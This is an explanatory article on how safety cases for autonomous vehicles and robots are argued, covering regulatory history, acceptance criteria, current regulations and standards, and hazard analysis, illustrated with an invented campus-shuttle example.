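# Safety cases for autonomous systems: what the written argument must establish and where a formal model of the system fits in

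## What a safety case is and what an autonomous system adds

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The people who build or run the system write it, and someone else, often a regulator, decides whether to accept it. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways have written safety cases for decades. Developers of self-driving vehicles, drones and mobile robots now write them too, but the argument is harder to make for these machines.

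Definitions vary little from one industry to the next. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case*, a glossary entry taken from a British defence standard, says the case must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, examines a similar definition word by word. The system has to be "acceptably" safe because nothing can be made absolutely safe, so the writer has to compare the remaining risk with some idea of what is tolerable. The case also needs a "context" because almost anything is dangerous in the wrong use. Kelly invites the reader to argue the safety of a house-brick, which is harmless in a wall but can kill if dropped from a scaffold.

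Every safety case has three parts. The claim is what the writer asserts, the evidence is the set of facts the case rests on, and the argument is the reasoning that leads from those facts to the claim. A library that lends its staff a stepladder could write a very small one:

- Use and place: staff shelving books, on the level floor of the reading room.
- Claim: the stepladder is safe enough for that use.
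- Argument: a person on the ladder comes to harm if it breaks, slips or tips over, and the library has dealt with all three.
- Evidence: the maker's load test, last month's inspection of the rubber feet, and the rule against standing on the top step.

An argument without evidence is only opinion, and a reader given only evidence, such as a load test and an inspection sheet, has to guess why it matters. Kelly often found evidence without an argument when reviewing real safety cases. Some contained hundreds of pages of fault trees (diagrams of how component failures combine into an accident) but almost nothing on how they related to safety. Kelly remarks that a company can own a document titled "Safety Case" and still have no safety case. Writing the argument down also lets critics challenge it. For example, a critic could ask whether breaking, slipping and tipping are the only ways the ladder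 can hurt someone, since a colleague could push a book trolley into it.

### From rules to arguments

Early safety laws specified what owners had to install. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, gives the example of Hartley Colliery, where 204 miners suffocated in 1862 after the beam of a pumping engine broke and blocked the only shaft. Parliament then required at least two outlets for every seam. Such rules work well against the kind of accident that prompted them, but not against new kinds.

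After the fire at the Windscale reactor in 1957, British nuclear engineers took another course and began to write an account of each plant's design and the reasons for it. Legislation made this compulsory in 1965. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens generalised the idea, arguing that whoever creates a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that the law should set goals and leave the methods open. Parliament built the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 on that principle. Explosions and leaks at chemical plants in the same decade, at Flixborough in England and Seveso in Italy, led to a European directive that required hazardous sites on land to produce a safety report.

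Parliament formally extended the 1974 Act offshore in 1977, but crucial regulations under it never applied there, according to The Independent. On 6 July 1988, hydrocarbons leaked on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea, vaporised and caught fire. The disaster killed 165 workers and two rescuers, according to Pape's *The Role of QRA in Offshore Safety Cases* (1992). Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found management failures everywhere. In *Drilling Ahead*, Drilling Contractor's account of a conference held 25 years later, he lists some of them: no procedure for shift handovers, poor training, and a permit-to-work system (the paperwork that controls who may work on which equipment) that staff often ignored. Piper Alpha had safety rules, but in Kelly's reading its operators had never shown that they had thought about safety systematically.

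Cullen published his report in November 1990 with 106 recommendations. The first, quoted in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), was that the law should require operators to submit a safety case for each installation. Barrell, who then ran the offshore division of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British safety regulator, compares this new duty with the one on land in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (1992). A chemical plant's report only had to give certain information, but an offshore safety case had to demonstrate that the arrangements were adequate, and the regulator had to accept or refuse it. An operator could decline a precaution if it could prove that the cost was out of all proportion to the risk. After 30 November 1995 nobody could lawfully run an installation in British waters without an accepted case.

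According to Rushby, reportable offshore accidents in the UK fell by more than 75% within a decade, but safety cases do not account for the whole drop. Researchers interviewed managers at 21 companies for HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). Nine companies acknowledged that the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, and ten others named the Cullen report as the main influence. The industry had also changed a good deal of hardware straight after the fire. Managers generally supported the idea of the safety case but complained about the paperwork.

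The complaint was still current in 2025, when Hawkins's *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* described cases that engineers write after the design is finished and then leave unused. Hawkins cites Charles Haddon-Cave's report on the 2006 loss of a British military Nimrod aircraft, which called the aircraft's safety case essentially a paperwork exercise. In June 2026 the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear regulator, replaced two guides for its inspectors with a single simpler one. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) says the aim was to help operators make their cases working documents again. ONR's current guide, *Safety cases*, treats the operator, rather than the regulator, as the "owner and prime user" of the case.

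### Certificates and test reports

People often mistake two other documents for a safety case. One is a certificate of compliance, which records that somebody checked a product against a published standard and it passed. The argument behind the certificate was made by the committee that wrote the standard. The committee reasoned that products with certain properties would be safe enough, then published the list of properties without the reasoning.

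Rushby's example is DO-178C, the guidelines for airliner software. They set 71 objectives for the most critical software but give no explicit rationale for any of them. Even so, as of 2015 Rushby knew of no serious airliner incident that investigators had traced to faulty software. Compliance works well where the technology changes slowly and developers have long experience with it. A developer who wants to use a method that the committee behind the guidelines never considered, such as training a neural network, may do so by explaining why the new method meets the safety objectives. That is hard to do when nobody has written down why the old method meets them.

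Rushby tried to reconstruct the missing argument for one small part of DO-178C, the part on whether the software requirements correctly represent the system requirements. He quickly found an ambiguity in one objective. Its title suggests tracing the software requirements back to the system requirements, but its explanatory text suggests tracing in the opposite direction. An engineer can mark the objective as met without noticing the ambiguity, but has to confront it when explaining how the objective contributes to safety.

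A test report records what happened in particular trials. If a driverless vehicle completes 500 laps of a dry track without leaving its lane, that is useful evidence, but it doesn't show what happens in rain, on another road, or after the next software update. Test reports and certificates both belong in a safety case, where the argument must explain how much of the safety claim each one supports.

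### Taking away the driver

Many cars have a lane-keeping assistant. If its camera mistakes a seam of tar for a lane marking, the car drifts and the driver pulls it back. The maker's safety argument can rely on the driver to make that correction. In a vehicle without a driver, every error that a person used to correct needs its own claim and evidence, including the errors nobody recorded because drivers corrected them without thinking.

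The surroundings are harder to describe as well. Engineers who design a reactor's shutdown system know which signals will reach it, and they or their colleagues also designed the building around the reactor. A street can contain cyclists, roadworks, loose dogs and much else. Developers cannot list everything the system might meet, so they state an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions of place, weather, speed and traffic in which they intend it to operate. A narrower ODD makes the safety case easier to argue but the vehicle less useful. The ODD plays the same role as the reading room's level floor in the stepladder example, but the conditions around a vehicle can change while it is operating. Fog can form halfway through a journey, so the case must also show that the vehicle, or someone watching over it, will notice and respond.

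Autonomous systems also differ in their software. Traditional safety cases rest on a specification. Engineers write down what each part should do, search systematically for ways it could fail, and gather evidence that it behaves as specified. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines how researchers have recently taken up safety cases for general-purpose AI systems, whose capabilities developers discover only after training. A network that steers a vehicle is far smaller and does a single job, but it presents the same difficulty because its developers chose the training data and the training goal rather than writing down the behaviour line by line. An engineer can print out every number in the network and still be unable to tell from them how the vehicle will steer when a puddle reflects the lane marking.

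### Sense, decide, act

The parts are easier to see in an invented example, a driverless shuttle that carries passengers around a marked loop on a university campus. Its ODD is that loop in daylight, without snow or ice, at no more than 18 km/h, with pedestrians and bicycles about. The shuttle is 2.1 m wide and the lane is 3.5 m wide, which leaves 70 cm on each side when the shuttle is centred. These figures and those that follow are only illustrative.

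The shuttle senses, decides and acts twice a second. A camera and its software measure the offset, which is how far the shuttle is from the centre of the lane. A rule called the policy, here a trained neural network, turns that measurement into a steering correction. The wheels then turn and the shuttle rolls forward 2.5 m, while wind, the slope of the road and a worn tyre push it a little to one side. The next cycle begins by measuring the new offset.

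A system model is a mathematical description of how the state of the system changes under the policy's actions and outside disturbances. For the shuttle, a very crude one will do:

next offset = present offset + steering correction + sideways push

In symbols this is *x*(*t*+1) = *x*(*t*) + *u*(*t*) + *w*(*t*), with all distances in metres. The policy, written π, works from the measured offset, which differs from the true one by some error *e*. So the correction is *u*(*t*) = π(*x*(*t*) + *e*(*t*)). Putting this into the first equation gives

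*x*(*t*+1) = *x*(*t*) + π(*x*(*t*) + *e*(*t*)) + *w*(*t*)

The policy and the system act on each other over time, which engineers call a closed loop. What the policy does now changes what the camera sees next, which changes what the policy does after that.

Checking the policy without the loop is not enough, because a policy can look reasonable on every single picture and still drive badly. Suppose it always steers back towards the centre, but by 2.1 times the offset it measures. Without pushes or measurement errors, a shuttle 10 cm to the left ends up 11 cm to the right, then about 12 cm to the left, and the swings keep growing. Each correction is in the right direction, so the fault shows only when the corrections follow one another.

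Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra argue in *The future of goal-based assurance cases* that nobody can judge any component's safety in isolation, because safety depends on where the component operates. The same steering network might work well in this shuttle but badly in a heavier one that responds more slowly.

### A proof is about a model

Suppose a mathematician proves from the last equation that a shuttle starting near the centre never gets more than 70 cm away from it, assuming the camera is never wrong by more than 10 cm and no push exceeds 5 cm in one step. The proof covers every possible sequence of errors and pushes within those limits. There are infinitely many such sequences, so no number of test laps could cover them all.

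But the result is about an equation. One afternoon, low sun falls on a wet road, and the camera software mistakes a bright streak for the edge of the lane. The measured offset is now wrong by a steady 80 cm. A policy that brings the measured offset to zero will bring the true offset to 80 cm, and the side of the shuttle will hang 10 cm over the line. The mathematics is correct, but one of its assumptions stopped being true on the road, which no proof could have prevented.

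A proof in a safety case is about a model of the system, but the safety case must support a conclusion about a machine in the world. The proof is deductive, so its conclusion must be true if its premises are. The safety case as a whole is inductive, which means its premises give strong reasons for the conclusion without guaranteeing it. Rushby notes that the engineers who developed structured safety cases understood this from the start, since nobody can test every path through even moderately sized software or know everything about the system's surroundings.

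Formal proof still matters. Bishop and colleagues count it among the kinds of argument a safety case may use, always relative to some initial assumptions. Other things being equal, they prefer such arguments to statistical ones, and statistical ones to arguments from staff experience or compliance with standards. They also point out that engineers can express a claim only in terms of what the model contains. The shuttle's model contains only an offset from the centre of the lane. It doesn't include pedestrians or brakes, so engineers can't use it to prove anything about stopping for a child who steps off the kerb.

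Airliner software has a good record, but Rushby writes that investigators have traced some serious incidents to faulty requirements that the software correctly implemented. In those cases, a proof that the software met its requirements would have succeeded without making the aircraft any safer.

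## Stating the main claim and the level of safety it must meet

The main claim is the statement at the top of a safety case, which everything below it must support. "The shuttle is safe" is a poor main claim because it doesn't specify what counts as safe, for whom or under what conditions. If the shuttle clips a kerb and nobody is hurt, a critic could call the claim false and the operator could call it true without either being wrong.

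### Writing a claim that someone can test

A usable claim names the machine and the version of its software. Retraining the campus shuttle's neural network could change how the shuttle steers at every point of the loop, so a claim about version 4.2 doesn't carry over to version 4.3 without further argument. The U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Congress has not passed, would require manufacturers to complete a safety case for each version of their driving system.

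The place and conditions in the claim come from the operational design domain (ODD). The claim should also cover the time from when conditions fall outside the ODD, such as when fog forms, until the shuttle has stopped somewhere safe, because the passengers are still on board.

The claim should also name the groups of people at risk, because a vehicle endangers them in different ways. A passenger can fall when it brakes hard, and a cyclist can be squeezed against the kerb.

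Exposure is the amount of driving over which the writer counts the harm. Suppose the operator would accept one serious injury to a pedestrian in every 10 million km. At that rate, a town with one shuttle that covers 25,000 km a year should expect about one such injury every 400 years, but a town with 400 of these shuttles should expect about one a year. Whoever accepts the risk ought to know the expected number of injuries for the whole fleet as well as the rate per kilometre.

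The writer must also decide which injuries count. If a delivery van runs into the back of a stationary shuttle, the shuttle was involved in the crash but did not cause it. A claim that covers every injury in a crash involving the shuttle is harder to meet than one that covers only injuries the shuttle causes, but it is easier to check because nobody has to settle who was to blame.

With invented figures, the rewritten claim might read:

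> Shuttle model A with driving software 4.2 will carry passengers on the marked campus loop for two years, in daylight, without snow or ice, at no more than 18 km/h. During that service, and while the shuttle is stopping after any of these conditions fails, the expected rate of serious injuries involving it will be below one per 10 million km for each of passengers, pedestrians and cyclists, counted separately.

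A critic can now challenge specific parts of the claim, for instance by asking how the shuttle detects that daylight has ended. The shuttle will cover only 50,000 km in the two years, which is too little to confirm the rate by counting injuries on one campus, so the case needs other evidence as well. The writer must also justify the figure of one in 10 million, which may be too lax or needlessly strict. That requires an acceptance criterion, which is a rule for deciding how much risk is low enough.

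### How much risk is acceptable

Carmakers usually aim for the "absence of unreasonable risk". ISO 26262, the main international standard on failures in vehicle electronics, defines unreasonable risk as risk "judged to be unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". This phrase fits almost any legal system, and engineers can apply it to one hazard at a time, so that a good overall record doesn't excuse one obvious danger. But the definition mostly replaces "unreasonable" with "unacceptable", so the safety case writer still has to supply a number or a comparison and defend it.

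British safety law instead requires those who create a risk to reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. This is the principle behind the offshore rule that let an operator decline a precaution only if its cost was out of all proportion to the risk. Suppose a second camera would cut the chance that the shuttle kills someone during its working life from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. If the operator values preventing one death at £2 million, that reduction is worth £2,000. A £3,000 camera costs more than the reduction is worth, but not out of all proportion to it, so the operator should fit it. If the camera cost £100,000, the operator could reasonably refuse.

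This criterion has the advantage of continuing to apply after an operator has met a fixed target, so the operator must still make a cheap improvement when one turns up. Its weakness is that a dangerous machine could satisfy it if every remedy were expensive enough, so HSE also sets a ceiling on risk. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), HSE suggested a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year on the risk of death that an activity imposes on a member of the public, and regarded a risk below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable.

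Comparing the machine with human drivers avoids putting a price on a life. In 2017 the German government's ethics commission on automated driving made a "positive balance of risks" a condition of licensing, meaning that automated vehicles should do less harm than human drivers. A strong argument for this condition is that fewer people get hurt if automated vehicles meet it as they replace human drivers. Crash records also supply a baseline, although the writer must choose it carefully. National figures include crashes on motorways and icy nights, which the campus shuttle never encounters, so the shuttle could have a lower crash rate than the national average and still be less safe than the minibus it replaced.

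Even a fair baseline can hide a group that the change has made worse off. Suppose the university compares the shuttle with its old minibus over a million laps each and counts injuries of every severity:

| People injured per million laps (invented figures) | Minibus with a driver | Driverless shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers | 6 | 2 |
| Pedestrians | 3 | 2 |
| Cyclists | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 7 |

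A shuttle could reduce total injuries by 30% while tripling injuries to cyclists if it brakes gently, so that fewer passengers fall, but passes bicycles too closely. Its operator would still pass if the claim required only fewer injuries on average. The cyclists gain nothing from the smoother ride and never agreed to the added risk. Setting a separate limit for each group, as the rewritten claim does, would expose the problem if the writer has chosen the right groups. If crash reports don't record whether an injured pedestrian used a wheelchair, a rise in injuries to wheelchair users could go unnoticed.

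The average injury rate for human drivers includes bad drivers. Imagine 100 people who all drive the same distance. Ninety are careful and each injure one person per million km, while ten are reckless and each injure 21. The average is three. A machine that injures two people per million km injures a third fewer than the average, but it is twice as dangerous as the careful drivers, so anyone who switches from riding with one of them to riding in the machine is worse off.

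Many regulators compare the machine with a careful and competent driver. British courts already use this standard for the offence of careless driving, which a motorist commits by falling below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver. Engineers find the standard harder to measure, because police record crashes but nobody keeps separate statistics for careful drivers. The developer therefore has to build a model of the careful driver, and making that modelled driver slow to react makes the standard easier for the machine to meet.

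It also matters whether the comparison with human drivers covers a whole year of driving or each situation separately. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over to the side of the road and dragged her about 6 m. A careful driver would have got out to look, so a fleet that behaved this way would fail the comparison in that situation even if its crash record over the year was better than that of human drivers.

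These criteria can be combined. The shuttle's operator could estimate how often a careful minibus driver would injure people on the same loop and use the result to set the limit for each group. The operator would then keep making improvements until the next one cost far more than it was worth.

### What regulators ask for

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the United Nations body known as WP.29, approved the first global rules for automated driving systems. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists the two versions as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that they share most of their technical content but differ in legal force. The UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals.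 The EU, Japan and South Korea use this system. The GTR is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada, and each country decides whether to write it into its own law.

The UN Regulation is not yet in force. In a formal notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave governments six months to object. If no more than a fifth of them object, the regulation takes effect when that period ends, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. UN News, in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, expected the rules to take effect in roughly a month.

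Both texts combine two of the acceptance criteria. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer must support this claim with a safety case. In Europe, the authority that approves vehicles will review the case, and manufacturers must keep monitoring their vehicles once they are on the road.

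The texts contain few numbers. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* reports that, at a WP.29 session in March, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely less on strict tests with pass marks than on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's reading of the draft GTR, quotes some of the clauses on driving, including "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". Taken literally, that clause requires that the ADS never cause a collision, which no evidence could establish. The writer of a safety case has to read it together with the clause on unreasonable risk and argue that the remaining chance of causing a collision is acceptably small.

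Other clauses are more useful as a checklist. The manufacturer must describe how it chose test scenarios to cover the "reasonably foreseeable situations and conditions" the system will meet, a phrase GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* reproduces from a correction to the draft guidance. Further changes to the GTR that drafters proposed shortly before the vote would require manufacturers to document the limitations of each simulation tool and describe how the system responds to failures, for example by switching to a fallback (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, 2026). Final drafts of more amendments are due by January 2029, so a writer should record which edition of the rules the case addresses.

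The EU's 2022 regulation on automated driving systems suggests, as an indication only, a safety level of one death per 10 million hours of operation. The campus shuttle runs for about 2,000 hours a year, so it would take 5,000 years to accumulate 10 million hours.

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to prepare a statement of safety principles, and they began gathering views on it in June 2025. The Act gives them two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and the roads should be safer with these vehicles than without them. The second aim concerns total harm, so vehicles that were safer than the average driver but less safe than a careful and competent one could achieve it and still miss the first aim, as the machine that injured two people per million km would.

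China's mandatory standard GB 44721:2026 goes further in prescribing what a vehicle must do. It covers Level 3 vehicles, where the system may ask a person to take over, and Level 4 vehicles, where the system needs no such person within its ODD. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China published the standard on 30 July 2026 and will apply it to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. If the person in a Level 3 vehicle fails to take over, the vehicle must be able to change lanes and must aim to stop safely at the roadside. If a severe failure makes that unsafe, it must at least stop within its lane. A Chinese representative told the UN drafters that the standard builds on the GTR draft and adds more detailed provisions. A developer in China therefore has less freedom to argue that another fallback would be as safe.

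### The American bill and the dispute over self-certification

The vote on the GTR did not change American law. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, would first have to make its own rule, a process that Covington (2026), another law firm, calls lengthy and uncertain. The SELF DRIVE Act (H.R. 7390) would itself bar manufacturers from selling an automated driving system without a safety case, and would require NHTSA to issue a matching safety standard by 30 September 2027.

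H.R. 7390, which Representative Bob Latta introduced on 5 February 2026, required the safety case to support the conclusion that the system "will not present an unreasonable risk of accidents, death, or injury". The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026), a replacement text, followed three days later. It still requires a safety case, but the case must now show that the system meets "the need for motor vehicle safety". The change matters less than it seems, because existing federal law already defines motor vehicle safety as protection against unreasonable risk. In both versions, the case must describe the hardware, the software and the operational design domain (ODD), and include the hazard analyses and acceptance criteria the manufacturer used. It must also explain how the vehicle detects the limits of its ODD and what it does there.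 The replacement adds optional contents, including the manufacturer's safety management and its process for checking software updates.

The bill has made little progress since. On 10 February a House subcommittee voted 12 to 11 to forward it, as Bill Sponsor's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* records. According to Smart Cities Dive (2026), Debbie Dingell, its Democratic co-sponsor, had withdrawn her support and voted no. In August PolicySoup's *H.R. 7390 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still listed it in committee. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in January 2027.

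Part of the disagreement is about who checks the case. European authorities test and approve a vehicle before it goes on sale, whereas American manufacturers certify their own. The bill would extend self-certification to safety cases, since a manufacturer would have to give its case to the government only on request. The consumer group Consumer Reports objects that manufacturers could certify their own safety claims "without independent verification".

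Supporters of the bill have mostly talked about other things, such as the benefit of one national standard. The closest thing to a reply is Marc Scribner's defense of the approach in a similar bill for driverless trucks, under which manufacturers would make their own case that a truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. Scribner, a policy analyst at the Reason Foundation, points out in Reason's *House Transportation Bill Eliminates Obscure Rule That Effectively Bans Driverless Trucks* (2026) that nobody yet agrees on the right performance standard or how to test for it. The truck bill cleared its committee in May, but the full House never voted on it, according to Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?*.

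Scribner gives a good reason to prefer a safety case to a fixed test, but not a reason to keep outsiders from reading the case before the vehicle goes on sale. The UN Regulation also avoids most fixed tests, but an authority still reviews the case. Self-certification makes more sense for traditional American standards, which by law must be specific and objective, so that NHTSA can buy a car and repeat the test. NHTSA can't check a safety case it hasn't seen. Supporters of self-certification could answer that NHTSA may ask for the case at any time and already investigates crashes. In May 2026 it opened an investigation into the developer Avride, whose vehicles had crashed in Texas. Such an investigation can prevent further crashes, but it came after crashes that a review before sale might have prevented.

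### What the technical standards cover

Laws say little about how to build a safety case, so engineers turn to technical standards, which cover different kinds of problems. If a cable to the shuttle's steering motor breaks, the shuttle has malfunctioned, and ISO 26262 applies. Engineers following this standard rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well the people involved could control it. They then apply stricter methods to the worse hazards and collect the results in a safety case. For an ordinary car, the rating for control depends heavily on the driver. The shuttle has no driver, so its developer can't use a driver's skill to argue for a lower rating.

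Low sun on a wet road can cause the camera software to make errors even when every part works as its designers intended, because the design isn't good enough for those conditions. ISO 21448 covers this kind of hazard, along with misuse that the developer could have foreseen. Developers who follow it search for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, improve the design or restrict its use, and then argue that few such conditions remain undiscovered.

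ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, brings these concerns together for vehicles at Levels 3 and 4. It gives guidance on designing, verifying and validating the whole driving system, including its cybersecurity. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers the safety case itself for machines that operate without human supervision. It contains long lists of topics and pitfalls that the writer must consider and sets requirements for independent assessment, but it doesn't prescribe a particular design or test. None of these standards specifies whether one serious injury per 10 million km is acceptable for the shuttle.

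### Drones, ships and inspection robots

Regulators take different approaches to other machines. In Europe, drone operators who need individual permission for a flight use a method called the Specific Operations Risk Assessment. They grade the danger to people on the ground based on the drone's size and speed and the number of people below, and they grade the danger to other aircraft separately. The two grades together determine how much evidence the operator must give the regulator. For autonomous cargo ships, the International Maritime Organization has worked on a code that sets goals and leaves the methods open, with a voluntary version to come before a mandatory one. An inspection robot in a nuclear plant may never meet a member of the public, but it could knock a valve or block an escape route, so its main claim has to cover what it might do to the plant, and the argument belongs within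 the plant's own safety case. Companies that sell such robots in the EU must also comply with a new Machinery Regulation from January 2027.

### One developer's criteria

In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), Favarò and colleagues at Waymo set out the twelve acceptance criteria the robotaxi company uses to decide whether new driving software is ready for release. Some concern the engineering, such as system safety and cybersecurity. Others concern the vehicle's behaviour, including its predicted collision risk, its performance in collision avoidance tests, and its interactions with pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users.

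Several comparisons from the shuttle example reappear in this list. The predicted collision risk is an overall figure, so it can hide an increase in risk for one group. The separate criterion for vulnerable road users partly guards against that. For collision avoidance, Waymo has compared its software with a model of a human driver who is never impaired and always watches the road, which is one way to define the careful and competent driver precisely. Another criterion covers vehicles that impede progress. A robotaxi that stops in the road whenever it is unsure will rarely hit anything, but it may block an ambulance.

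Waymo's main claim is the absence of unreasonable risk, and it uses twelve criteria to define what that means in practice. But Waymo published the criteria without their numerical thresholds, so outsiders can judge whether the list covers the right subjects but not whether the limits are strict enough.

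## Turning hazards into a safe region

The shuttle's main claim is that serious injuries will stay below one per 10 million km for each group of people. An engineer can't tell from one camera image whether the shuttle is about to break that limit. The writer therefore works back from the harm to a vehicle state that precedes it, then turns that state into a requirement and a formula that a computer can check twice a second.

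Suppose the harm is an injury to a pedestrian whom the shuttle hits on the footway. The hazard is having part of the shuttle over the footway, because that state can lead to the injury. It counts as a hazard even when the footway is empty, because the designers can control where the shuttle goes but not who stands on the footway. VTT, a Finnish research organisation, similarly defines a hazard as a state that precedes a loss and that designers can eliminate or control. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes inverting a hazard to get a requirement, which here is that no part of the shuttle shall be over the footway. The safe region is the set of states that meet this requirement.

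*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat, 2026) also treats hazards as sets of states, but it includes every state with a nonzero chance of leading to a loss. Taken literally, this covers almost every moment on a public road, since a lorry can run into a parked shuttle. The paper therefore adds a risk threshold above which the vehicle should act. The writer of a safety case also needs a threshold and has to justify where it is set.

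### Failed parts and unsafe commands

Engineers use the older methods of hazard analysis to look for parts that can fail. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they go through the parts one by one and ask how each could fail and what would follow. If the cable to the shuttle's steering motor breaks, the wheels stay where they are and the shuttle drifts. A fault tree works in the opposite direction, from the accident back to the failures that could cause it. If the steering motor fails once in 10,000 hours and its backup fails to take over one time in 100, the shuttle loses its steering once in a million hours. That calculation is correct only if the two failures are independent, but one flooded connector could disable both motors.

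Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) explains that such calculations assume that each part works independently, that each behaves the same alone as in the whole machine, and that there are no feedback loops. But the shuttle's steering is a feedback loop, and a policy that overcorrects can make the shuttle swing wider and wider even when the camera, computer and motor all work correctly.

The handbook describes several losses in which no part failed. The software of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown, which it detected through sensors in the legs. Those sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but the software requirements didn't mention it. According to the handbook, the software treated the false signals as touchdown and cut the engines 40 m above the ground.

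Leveson and Thomas's alternative, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), looks at commands. The analysts name the losses and hazards, then draw a diagram of what controls what and which feedback comes back. They search the diagram for unsafe control actions, and finally work out how each one could come about. A command is unsafe only in a particular context: "steer 20 cm to the left" is right for a shuttle 20 cm too far to the right and wrong for one that is already centred. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, lists four ways a command can be hazardous, which look like this for the shuttle:

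| Problem with the command | Example beside the footway |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The shuttle drifts towards the kerb and the policy doesn't correct it |
| Given when unsafe | The shuttle is centred, but the policy follows a seam of tar towards the kerb |
| Too early or too late | A gust pushes the shuttle sideways and the correction arrives after it has crossed the line |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The wheels stay turned after the shuttle is back in the centre |

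The analysts then look for causes. Thomas notes that accidents often occur when a controller's model of the process it controls is wrong. In the tar example, the camera software reports an offset that doesn't exist. That suggests a requirement on the camera software, even though nothing in it is broken.

Leveson and Thomas are promoting their own method, and the contrast between STPA and FMEA is less sharp in practice. A careful FMEA team can list "camera reports a wrong offset" as a failure, but they have to think of it themselves, whereas STPA prompts them to consider such errors for every command. However, STPA doesn't produce a failure rate. The shuttle's main claim contains a number, so its developer still needs failure calculations for the hardware and some other quantitative evidence for the software.

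### Requirements from operating scenarios

In *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, a method from the University of York, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) first ask developers to define what the system does on its own and where it does it. They call the description of where it operates an operational domain model, which for a road vehicle is the ODD. An entry in the model that just reads "wall" would be too coarse for an office robot, because lidar, which measures distance with laser light, can miss a translucent wall. For a shuttle among pedestrians, they advise listing children and adults separately.

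Developers then write operating scenarios, such as "the shuttle passes a person waiting at the kerb". They break each scenario into steps and mark the points where the system has to choose. At each point, they list the options and compare the real situation with the system's internal picture of it. SACE works through the example of a robot with an object in its path. If the robot has detected the object, driving on causes a collision, driving on slowly causes a milder one, going round is safe, and stopping may block the way. If the robot hasn't detected the object, going round isn't an option.

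The result is a list of hazardous scenarios, each described by what the system is doing, the state of the surroundings and the decision. One example for the shuttle is "The shuttle is driving beside the footway, a person is standing at the kerb, and the shuttle steers across the edge of its lane." The descriptions leave out the system's internal estimate of the situation because a wrong estimate is only one possible cause of the decision. The policy could steer the wrong way even if the camera had measured the offset correctly.

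For each hazardous scenario, the developer writes a requirement on behaviour that an outsider could observe, such as "While driving beside the footway, the shuttle shall keep its whole body inside the lane." Hawkins and colleagues would object to a requirement on the steering motor at this stage, since the engineers may not have settled the design. Once the design is settled, the engineers divide the requirement among the components, for instance by limiting the camera's error and the steering motor's delay. They also have to justify that the shuttle will stay in its lane if every component meets its requirement. A mathematical proof about the closed loop can supply part of that justification.

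SACE covers only hazards that come from autonomy. A door that traps a passenger's hand needs a conventional analysis alongside it.

### The shuttle's region in numbers

The campus lane is 3.5 m wide for most of the loop. On one stretch, beside a footway, it narrows to 3.2 m. The shuttle is 2.1 m wide, so when it is centred the gap on each side is

(3.2 − 2.1) / 2 = 0.55 m

The whole gap isn't available, because the shuttle doesn't always point straight ahead. If it is 5 m long and turned by one degree, its front corner is about 4 cm further out than its middle. The developer sets aside 5 cm for this heading error, which leaves 0.5 m. With *x* as the offset of the shuttle's middle from the centre of the lane, in metres, the safe region is

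−0.5 ≤ *x* ≤ 0.5

The developer uses this region for the whole loop, although the wider parts would allow a larger one. The 5 cm allowance is also a new assumption. It is enough only while the heading error stays below about 1.1 degrees. The shuttle's simple model does not include heading, so the evidence for that limit must come from elsewhere.

Next, the developer decides that the shuttle may leave the region at most once in 100,000 operating hours. Rates of this kind are common in vehicle safety. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) notes that ISO 21448 gives a maximum number of incidents per hour as an example of an acceptance criterion.

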